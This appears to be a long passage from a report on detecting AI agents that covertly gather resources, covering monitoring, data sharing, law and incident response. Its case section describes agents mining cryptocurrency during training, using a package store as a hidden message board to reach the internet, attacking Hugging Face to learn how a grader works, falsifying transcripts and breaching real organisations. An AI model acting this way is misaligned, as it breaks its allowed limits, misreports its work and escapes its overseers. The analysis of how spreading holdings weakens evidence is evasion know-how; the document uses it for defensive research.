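According to Bollinger and colleagues, monitoring traffic to the large inference providers is the most reliable way to detect a rogue agent today. One of the four experts they interviewed about infrastructure, a cybersecurity director, called it "the single most reliable detection strategy." He reasoned that only a few providers can run frontier models, because these models need many processors, 72 or more for some designs. An agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of those providers each time it reasons.

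The argument doesn't cover an agent that runs a capable model on its own hardware, because such an agent sends no requests to an inference provider. The interviewees doubted local models run on consumer machines, which one of them priced at under $5,000, but those doubts don't apply to a rented server with eight accelerators. An inference provider would have no record of an agent running there, although the company that rents out the server would.

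Ordinary AI use weakens the claim further. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 machines runs an unauthorised agent. An investigator has 11 machines to check if ten others contact an inference provider for legitimate reasons, and 601 if 600 do. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is unreliable and that only unusual scale or timing stands out. The agent's output could easily be too small to stand out by scale. Five million tokens a day is about 20 megabytes of text, less data than half a minute of high-definition video. Another interviewee thought it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people.

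The company can narrow the search by recording which machines should use AI and which providers it pays. Even a single connection to a provider it has no contract with would then stand out. A second account with the same provider is harder to detect because the destination doesn't change. The company could compare the number of requests on its bill with the number it estimates from its encrypted traffic. If the provider billed for 10,000 requests and the estimate is about 15,000, somebody may be using another account. A difference of 2% would be smaller than the error in the estimate.

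Access to the data is the other difficulty. Bollinger and colleagues classify network traces as "semi-open", meaning that they require access to a platform or network, even though they present this kind of monitoring as possible with existing open-source methods and without cooperation from AI companies. An outside researcher can search certificate logs but can't see which machines contacted a model provider. A company's network team can see that for its own machines, and an internet provider can see it for its customers, though privacy law usually restricts what the provider may do with the information.

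The inference provider is in a better position than either because it can connect the requests to an account and a payment, and can often read them. One interviewee considered voluntary sharing of such data for AI safety "deeply unlikely" and thought only regulation would bring it about. So the claim is strongest for a provider examining its own customers or a company watching its own machines, and weak for an independent observer.

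### How long human intruders last

People who break into networks and stay there provide some evidence of how well monitoring works against a patient opponent. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the security firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers, cases in which the intruders try to keep access for a long time, the median was 122 days.

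The overall median is a poor guide to a patient AI because many criminals want their victims to notice them. In ransomware cases, where the attacker demands payment, 44% of victims learned of the break-in from the attacker. Across all cases, the organisation found the first evidence itself 52% of the time, heard from an outsider 34% of the time, and heard from the attacker 14% of the time. Excluding cases where the attackers announced themselves, outsiders account for about 40% of discoveries. A monitoring team therefore needs a way to receive outside warnings, such as an address that someone checks every day.

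Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders continuing access, lasted much longer, going undiscovered for 393 days on average. Mandiant warns that organisations that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't establish how such an intruder got in. In an average case, the first 303 days of records would be gone by the time the intrusion was discovered. The firm recommends storing logs centrally for longer and analysing traffic from network devices that can't run ordinary security software.

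The Volt Typhoon intrusions, by a group backed by the Chinese state, show that intruders can keep access to a network for much longer than a year. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners reported indications that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. Ninety days of logs would cover about 5% of that time. The agencies already knew the group's characteristic methods, and they urged other operators of critical infrastructure to hunt for similar activity. Such a hunt searches existing records for a known signature and doesn't depend on an alarm going off. Because it needs those records, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* advises operators to turn on application, access and security logs and store them in a central system.

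Like the fraud figures, these durations leave out every case that nobody discovered. An AI's traffic would also differ from that of a human intruder, who has to keep contacting the victim's network from outside. An AI deployed inside an institution may need no outside connection until it buys something. But if its model runs on a provider's machines, it sends requests to them all day, and an investigator with the provider's logs would have much more to examine than one looking for an intruder who connects once a month.

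## Joining the records and judging an alarm

An AI that slowly accumulates resources leaves some evidence with every company it deals with, but no single company has all of it. Companies also differ in when they raise an alarm, how fast they react and what information they may legally share.

| Who is watching | What they see | Threshold | Speed | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Computing jobs, approvals, agents' transcripts | The company's choice | Within an hour for a flagged session, months for a small steady drain | Trade secrets, contracts, privacy of staff and customers |
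| Cloud provider | Hours rented, payment details, network addresses | About 750 advanced chips under the US export rule, for certain foreign-owned customers | Each monthly bill, if someone reviews it | Customer contracts, competition law |
| Bank | Income, spending, account holder | $10,000 in cash, or $5,000 with grounds for suspicion | Normally up to 30 days from detection to report | Secrecy of suspicion reports, privacy law |
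| Online platform | Sign-ups, devices, messages | The platform's choice | Minutes for a burst of sign-ups, possibly years for accounts opened slowly | Privacy law, especially for messages |
| Network operator | Destinations, times, volumes | The operator's choice | The first connection, if someone reviews new destinations | Privacy and communications law |
| Public-source investigator | Posts, public code, certificate logs, blockchains | The investigator's choice | Whenever somebody publishes something | Little, apart from privacy and defamation law |

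The law sets thresholds only for the bank and the cloud provider, and an AI that rents one server and pays electronically would not trigger them automatically. The other four can set theirs as low as they like, provided they can investigate the alarms that result. The investigator can share almost everything but sees the least. US law forbids a bank from revealing that it has filed a suspicious activity report. Banks may exchange information about suspected money laundering with one another, but this permission doesn't cover a cloud provider or an AI company.

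### Twelve traces and their ratings

Bollinger and colleagues rated 12 traces for feasibility and value. Feasibility is how reliably an analyst could detect the trace with today's public-source methods, and value is how much the analyst would learn from finding it. The last column below, which is not part of their ratings, shows who would usually have the best record.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Best record |
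|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High | Users |
| Work far more thorough or skilled than the task needs | High | High | The organisation using the AI |
| Traffic to inference providers | Medium | High | Network operator |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High | The organisation using the AI |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, or high with regulatory access | High | Cloud provider, network operator |
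| Purchases, budgets and filings that drift from stated aims | High | Medium | The institution, partly public |
| Public code, leaked keys, unapproved AI tools | High | Medium | Code-sharing platform |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | Public |
| Vendors' security and software components | Medium | Medium | Vendor |
| Statistical fingerprints of agents' infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Hosting companies, platforms |
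| Strange decisions, such as replaying training data | Medium | Medium | The organisation using the AI |
| Continuous activity at a non-human pace | Medium | Low | Platform |

Bollinger and colleagues call these ratings working assessments and expect to revise them. The ratings draw on 14 interviews, but the infrastructure chapter used only four of them and the behaviour chapter only three. The interviewees also disagreed about whether to flag anything abnormal. One thought this was the best way to find a threat nobody had seen before, while the security engineer quoted earlier had watched years of such attempts fail.

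Some of the ratings would change for a patient AI. Over-thorough work was rated high because all three people interviewed about behaviour expected a rogue AI to do far more than its task required, but a slow accumulator might do very little at a time. Purchasing records may deserve a rating above medium because they often go back decades. An auditor can therefore take a baseline from before the institution used AI, so that the baseline doesn't include a drain that began before monitoring did.

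The list also contains no bank records of payments. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that little research exists on the financial traces of agents and call such research a priority. The gap is serious for detecting slow accumulation because money connects many of the other holdings.

### What spreading does to the evidence

Several weak traces can be convincing together. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for unapproved agents on a company's Windows computers. It reads records that Windows already keeps, such as running programs, open connections and recent domain name look-ups. Each of these is ambiguous, so the program looks for several that point to the same software and outside service. It attaches the evidence to each finding so that an analyst can see the reason for it.

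That is possible because one company owns the computer and can read all the records on it. But an accumulator's holdings may be spread over many owners, which affects the evidence in two opposite ways.

Suppose an AI takes a total of A from a single stream of records whose noise has a standard deviation of s. The loss is then A/s standard deviations. If the AI instead takes A/n from each of n equally noisy streams, the loss in each is only A/(ns). An analyst who adds the streams together gets the whole of A back, but if their errors are independent, the noise of the sum is s√n. The loss is now

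A/(s√n) standard deviations

so spreading the same total over n streams weakens the combined evidence by a factor of √n.

Meanwhile, the number of possible links between holdings grows. Among n holdings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might share a card, a device or a recovery address. The table assumes a total loss of 6s and a 1% chance that a given pair has a link an investigator could find:

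| Holdings | Loss in each stream | Loss in the sum | Pairs | Expected links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 2 | 36 | 0.4 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 1 | 630 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 4,950 | 50 |

With 36 holdings, the sums are almost useless, but an investigator could expect to find about six links. She also needs those links to know which records to add. If she added the records of 10,000 customers, 36 of whom were the AI, the noise would be 100s and the loss only 6s.

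The number of links doesn't always grow this fast. If each new holding is connected only to the one that paid for it, 36 holdings have 35 links. If the holdings have nothing in common, there are no links to find, but each holding needs its own e-mail address, source of money and perhaps human helper, who is a possible witness.

An investigator can find a link between two holdings only if she can see both. Suppose the 36 holdings are divided equally among six companies that don't share records. Each company can check the 15 pairs among its six holdings, so together the companies can check 90 of the 630 pairs. The expected number of links they can find falls from 6.3 to 0.9. Most of the benefit of looking for links therefore depends on companies joining their records.

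### One real alarm in a thousand

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose misaligned AIs run 100 of 100 million accounts, and a test flags 99% of the AIs' accounts and only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 of the AIs' accounts and about 100,000 others, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At one hour per alarm, investigating them all would take about 55 people working full time for a year.

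The same result follows from a general rule:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of AI accounts flagged ÷ share of other accounts flagged)

The odds before the alarm are one to a million. The test multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, which raises them to about one to 1,000. A second, independent test that is equally good multiplies them by 990 again, to about even. That leaves about 98 of the AIs and 100 innocent customers, and one person could check these accounts in a few weeks.

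Real tests are rarely independent, though. For example, a two-person company might process documents overnight and put all its income back into computing. A bank might flag it because it pays no salaries, and a cloud provider because its server is busy at four in the morning. Both alarms have the same innocent cause, so the second adds little evidence. If 10% of the innocent accounts that fail the first test also fail the second, 10,000 false alarms remain instead of 100, and only about one alarm in 100 is real.

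Different tests can also miss an AI for the same reason. A person who poses as the owner may satisfy the bank, the cloud provider and the platform, especially if all three rely on the same identity documents. The second test should therefore have different weaknesses from the first. After an alarm about payments, an investigator would probably learn more by asking the owner what the server does than by checking the owner's passport again.

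The error rates in this example are invented, and no one has measured them for any test of this kind. The number of AIs is also a guess. If there were only one AI, two independent tests would still flag about 100 innocent accounts, and an investigator might find that every alarm was false.

### After an alarm

Suppose the freight company's bookkeeper sees the $40 hosting charge on the weekly list of new suppliers and can't find anyone who ordered the server.

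The company should first preserve the records, because many companies delete logs after 90 days. Staff can copy the agent's tool logs, the network logs and the card statement to storage that the agent can't reach. They can also record a hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if somebody changed the file. Staff should also ask the hosting company, e-mail provider and model provider to keep their records. Some model providers delete stored data at a business customer's request, so the company must make sure that the agent can't send such a request in the company's name.

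Staff should discuss the case on systems the agent can't read. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that an AI working beyond its authority inside an institution would probably start by finding out which monitoring tools were in use.

Next, the company should test the more ordinary explanations. Bollinger and colleagues recommend a method that the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer developed, in which an investigator lists all the plausible explanations and looks for evidence against each one. The freight company has at least three to rule out:

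- An error. The hosting company may have charged the wrong card, in which case nobody at the freight company will have visited its website.
- A crime by a person. An employee or a thief may have used the card number, in which case the agent's logs will show no order. Someone may also have tricked the agent with instructions hidden in an invoice, which would appear in its transcript.
- An authorised agent. A manager may have told the agent to set up a test server and forgotten about it, in which case the transcript will contain the request.

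If the transcript shows the agent ordering the server with no instruction from anyone, none of these explanations fits.

An outsider without the transcript will find it much harder to tell an AI from a person. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network advertised for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed many of the accounts. Their interviewees suggested that a rogue AI might be distinguished by repairing the security flaw it had used to break in, so that nobody else could follow. But human criminals have also done this to keep rivals off machines they had taken over. Security teams usually don't record whether an attack involved AI, because they can stop it without knowing.

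The company then looks for an accountable owner. If a manager can claim the server, explain its purpose and switch it off, the inquiry can end there. If nobody can, the company should cancel the agent's card and access keys and ask the hosting company to copy the server's disk and memory, then suspend it. The copies may be the best evidence of what the server was for.

Finally, investigators search for linked holdings. They look through old records for the card number, e-mail address and network address used for the server, and ask the other companies involved to do the same. If a holding they find has a new address or card attached, they add that to the search. They stop when a search finds nothing new.

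### Watching longer or acting at once

Investigators should sometimes search for an AI's other holdings before they contain the ones they know about. If they suspend one server, the AI will know that somebody has noticed it, and it may abandon or move the holdings they haven't found. In Bollinger and colleagues' story of an escaped research agent, investigators might have found the other copies if they had watched the known one for longer.

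But every extra day gives the AI time to do harm or spread. Suppose investigators know of two of an AI's ten holdings. Each week of watching reveals a tenth of those still hidden, and each week there is a 2% chance that the AI copies itself somewhere they can't reach. After ten weeks, the number of hidden holdings has fallen from eight to about three, and the chance that the AI has escaped is 18%. Waiting may be reasonable in that case. If the weekly chance of escape is 10%, the chance that the AI has escaped after ten weeks is 65%, and waiting is much harder to justify.

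The decision depends mainly on what the AI can do with the resources it is known to hold. Investigators can accept the risk of watching a small server that sends a few messages a day, but not an agent that can read a model's weights or is attacking outsiders. The UK institute was right to stop all its test runs within an hour of the alert, because its agents were contacting real people.

A partial restriction can reduce the risk while investigators watch. The freight company could lower the card's monthly limit to $50, enough for the server but not for a second one. The agent might still notice the change, so investigators should be ready to shut everything down quickly.

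### What companies may share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law that protects companies when they share security information. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), the act protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about threats, and from liability for monitoring their own systems or disclosing personal information related to a threat. The information they share is exempt from public-records requests and keeps its trade-secret protection. The law also limits how federal agencies may use it.

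These protections have been unreliable. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. A company planning a sharing arrangement that takes years to become useful can't count on protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

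The act also fits some of the evidence poorly. It covers indicators of cyber threats and measures against them, which clearly includes a stolen key or a hijacked server, but probably not a customer who pays on time, attacks nobody and has no identifiable owner. A cloud provider that passed on such a customer's details might therefore not be protected.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that AI and cloud companies copy the consortia in which banks share signs of fraud. The companies would share indicators of abnormal activity without revealing proprietary data. The proposal doesn't fit well with the doubts about voluntary sharing elsewhere in the paper, but they expect compulsory disclosure to fail in the current political climate. They also note that the financial consortia took years to build trust.

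### Duties to report an incident

Several governments require AI developers to report serious incidents. California has required it since January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

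A slow accumulation could easily fall outside these rules. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that loss of control counts as a critical incident in New York if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI that had only rented ten servers in secret would not meet that condition. Even the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold, according to state officials quoted in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

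The New York law also covers only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that a business doesn't automatically acquire a developer's duties by buying an AI application, so the freight company probably wouldn't have to report its agent. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting on open models and agents as well. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

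GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that they specify which data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways to attribute actions to a particular agent, and test legal protection for companies that report early. Near-miss reports would probably matter most for detecting slow accumulation, because a regulator who received 30 reports of unexplained servers from different companies could look for a common cause, even if each report was minor by itself. But New York's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outside researchers could not make that comparison unless the state published enough detail.

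### An independent international monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body to collect such evidence. It would watch for AI systems that depart from what people authorised them to do, and would treat small incidents as warnings of larger ones. It would leave regulation and emergency response to others. Governments, universities, civil society groups and individual investigators would all contribute, using mainly public sources. National AI safety institutes would help it get data that companies don't publish. The closest model is the IAEA's system for collecting public information, which complements its inspections of nuclear plants.

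They estimate the cost at about $50 million over the first two to three years and want most of it to come from philanthropists, with limits on the share from any one donor or region. The body would accept no company money, even through an intermediary foundation. This would make it independent of the companies it monitored, but not of its donors, who don't answer to voters and could lose interest.

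The body's main weakness for detecting slow accumulation is that it would have no power to demand data from cloud providers, banks or model providers. It would also be an attractive target for spies and, as the paper notes, possibly for an AI that wanted to know what investigators had found. At first, it would probably be most useful for comparing incident reports and agreeing on common formats for them, since it could do both without access to customer records.

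### Privacy, cost and the power to watch everyone

A system that joined bank, cloud, platform and network records could find many links that no single company can see. It would also reveal a lot about millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. In the earlier example, 100,000 innocent customers fail the first test, and some would have to explain their spending or lose an account. A government with access to the system could use it to trace journalists' sources or political donors, and outsiders would find it hard to check a promise to search only for AIs.

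The cost is hard to justify by the amounts taken. An AI might use $27,000 of inference a year, less than the salary of one investigator in many countries. The case for spending more therefore depends on how the AI might later use the resources it has gathered, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

One response is for companies to share records only after a narrow trigger, such as an alarm at one company followed by a question about a named account. Private set intersection can limit disclosure further, to the flagged customers that two companies have in common. But a narrow trigger works badly against an AI whose individual holdings all look ordinary.

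Suppose a bank and a cloud provider have the same 100 million customers, 100 of whom are AIs slowly accumulating resources, and the two companies' tests err independently. With a strict test, each company flags 0.1% of the innocent customers and 30% of the AIs. Both lists then include about nine AIs and 100 innocent customers. With a looser test, each company flags 1% of the innocent customers and 70% of the AIs, and the overlap grows to about 49 AIs and 10,000 innocent customers. The looser test therefore finds 40 more AIs but exposes about 9,900 more innocent people to scrutiny. The cryptography can't remove this tradeoff, and it can't match an owner who uses different names and cards at the two companies.

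The least intrusive measures are also among the most useful. Any company that uses agents can join its own records, as the freight company did with its card statement and its agent's logs. After a specific alarm, it can ask another company about one account and keep a record of the request for an outside auditor. Routine matching between companies needs stronger justification, and a trial on a few consenting business customers could measure its error rates first. Without such a trial, a government that wants to join everyone's records can't say how many AIs it would find or how many innocent people it would investigate.

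## How long unauthorised AI activity has gone unnoticed

Nobody has published the results of such a trial, so the only measured times come from real incidents. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents at several developers entered computer systems or used resources without authorisation, and the people involved later published at least some of the dates. In the table, "first alarm" means when a person or monitor first detected a problem, and "correct explanation" means when someone able to respond knew that AI agents were responsible.

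| Case | First act | First alarm | Correct explanation | Public disclosure | Who noticed, and by which trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining by ROME | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 31 December 2025 | Cloud provider's firewall, from outbound traffic |
| Agents' message board at OpenAI | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May | 27 June | 5 August | An OpenAI team, from an agent's activity |
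| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, from linked security signals |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | Mid-August | By 24 September | OpenAI, from old records of agents' activity |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | April | 23 July | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, from old test transcripts |
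| Three companies entered by Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown |

The table leaves out the UK institute's 122 runs and the agent that Symantec studied, which people had launched on purpose.

### Mining during a training run

ROME is a model that researchers trained to carry out long programming tasks with tools. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from their training servers early one morning. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

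The team first assumed this was an ordinary security incident, caused by either misconfigured rules for outbound traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and training logs. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

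Matching times in this way can be very strong evidence. Suppose one machine spends a tenth of its time on episodes in which the agent runs code. If the machine's alerts were unrelated to the agent and independent of one another, the chance of eight in a row falling within those episodes would be one in 100 million. The comparison has to be machine by machine, because some agent is always running code on a large cluster.

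The agent had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let an outsider reach the machine despite its firewall. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one. The researchers describe both as side effects of training the agent with rewards.

This case is the closest in the table to resource accumulation, because mining turns diverted compute into money, but it is also the worst documented. The researchers don't give dates, the amount of computing time lost, or who would have received the coins. The mining could have gone on for an hour or a month before the first alert. It took place inside an approved training job, where a compute ledger is weakest, and the first sign of it came from the firewall, not from the team's training metrics.

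### The message board at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of behaviour that OpenAI staff had seen weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, dates the main events to the minute. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could all reach the same store of software packages. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they ended up using the store as a message board.

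By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both this forbidden access and the messages agents were exchanging through the store. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a scan of the research network. Security staff traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

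The agents' heavy use of the store made it fail late on 4 July. Investigators then found an administrator account that no person had authorised. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that a message board existed or why it mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again and had started a new board.

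Someone able to respond therefore learned of the message board 46 days after the first note, but OpenAI didn't shut the board down for good until 20 July, 69 days after that note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The public first heard of the board in a conference presentation on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

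### The attack and how two companies identified it

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using passwords and keys left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to administrator-level control in several clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports the company's own reconstruction, which dates the first action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

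Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort through security records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the alarm came from linking several signals, none of which revealed the attack on its own. Most of the attack fell on a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. When it published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents used.

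OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitor flagged unusual activity by accounts in the research systems. The agents responsible were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, but this activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, while investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company.

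They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Each company had part of the explanation, and a single exchange of records was enough to complete it. Hugging Face also needed evidence from elsewhere to reconstruct what had happened. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's account of recovering agent logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base.

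### What METR and Redwood found

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack from the agents' side. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

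The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that tasks from this group made up 93% of those discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They could work out the right answers within hours, but they believed, wrongly, that the scoring software would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained properly. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

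For the same reason, the agents tried to falsify their transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, some of the commands shown were not the ones the agent had run, although all the falsification they saw was small in scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs. Either way, an investigator should check a transcript against records the agent can't alter, such as firewall logs.

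OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and those dates excluded the events of May. The company could also redact non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Breaches found in old records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor.

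In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its production data. In another incident, Mythos 5 needed an e-mail account to publish a malicious software package, and signing up for one required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a number in several ways, then found a free e-mail provider that didn't require one. The public registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

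OpenAI discovered the Medicare case while searching past activity. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* describes an agent that ran into access controls on a public statistics site while looking up Australian health spending on 18 June. The agent worked around them, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

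OpenAI's agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June, and OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August. It told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency that received the e-mail took until 15 September to inform the country's signals intelligence service and until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra, based on e-mails and text messages.

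Much less is known about Google's case. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* mentions that Gemini entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known incident of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April.

For three of the cases, the dates are good enough to separate the time a developer took to discover its agents' actions from the time it then took to tell anyone:

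| Case | First act to developer's discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | 12 to 16 weeks | 3 days | 6 days |

News reports often give a single figure of 84 days for the Medicare case, which combines the time to discovery with the delay in telling the government. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to discovery, while a legal deadline for reporting, such as New York's, would shorten only the delay that follows.

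### What hurried agents show about a patient one

Nearly all of these agents were trying to finish a task they had been given, and they made little effort to avoid attention. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets, and OpenAI's agents overloaded the store they depended on. If activity this conspicuous can go unnoticed for weeks, it would be unwise to assume that anyone would quickly notice an AI that took resources a little at a time.

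The weeks in the table aren't comparable to how long a slow accumulation would last, though. As far as the published accounts show, the Medicare agent finished with the site within a day or so, and the evidence then stayed in OpenAI's records until somebody looked. A rented server would keep producing bills and connections, giving a monitor a new chance to notice it every month. On the other hand, a break-in is much easier to recognise in old records than an ordinary-looking payment.

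The message board is a better comparison because it lasted for weeks. Each agent using it worked on its own task and then stopped, but what it left in the store was still there for the next one. On 9 July agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. On 19 July agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left, and used it to regain administrator access. The resources could build up without any of these agents having a long-term plan. A monitor that examines only agents' sessions would miss this, so it should also list the accounts, tokens and files that remain after a session ends, and check who needs them.

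### Why the cases give no detection rate

The table lists only the six cases that came to light. Nobody knows how many happened in total, so the detection rate can't be calculated. Anthropic found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but its review may have missed others.

The later discoveries also followed from the first. Hugging Face noticed an attack, and its evidence helped OpenAI explain what its agents had done. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's wider search turned up the Medicare access. How long the last two cases went unnoticed therefore depended mostly on when the attack on Hugging Face happened. Both breaches might have sat unnoticed in the records for five months longer if the attack had happened in December instead of July, and might still be there if Hugging Face had never noticed it.

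Long cases are also missing because agents able to do these things are new. A case that began in April 2026 and will take two years to discover can't be in any list yet. As with the fraud cases, the average duration of known incidents will tend to rise as slower ones are discovered, even if monitoring doesn't get worse.

METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. That would make the list longer and more reliable, but it would still omit incidents that nobody noticed.

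Two independent searches of the same records can give a rough estimate of how many breaches have been missed. Suppose one team finds six breaches, and a second team that has not seen the first team's list also finds six, including three of the same ones. The second team found half of the first team's breaches, so it probably found about half of all breaches, which suggests a total of 12. The teams found nine between them, so about three remain undetected. The estimate is too low if some breaches are hard for both teams to recognise, as breaches by a careful AI would be. In July Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. That review could produce this estimate if METR searched the transcripts before seeing Anthropic's findings.

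### What a planted test would have to measure

A company can know the true number of cases if it plants them itself, as with the harmless computing jobs without an owner described earlier. For the detection rate to be meaningful for slow accumulation, the exercise would have to record more than the number of planted cases the staff found.

A test should follow each planted case from the alarm to the explanation to the response. If monitors raise an alarm for 90% of the planted cases, staff correctly explain 60% of those alarms, and they act on half of the ones they explain, then the company stops only 27% of the cases. If OpenAI had tested only whether its monitors raised alarms, the events of 27 June would have counted as a success.

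The planted drains must also vary in size. With the ideal running total from earlier, a drain of 1s a day takes about 13 days to detect, and one of 0.1s a day takes about 430. A test that used only large drains would produce an excellent score within a month but give almost no evidence about how well small ones are detected.

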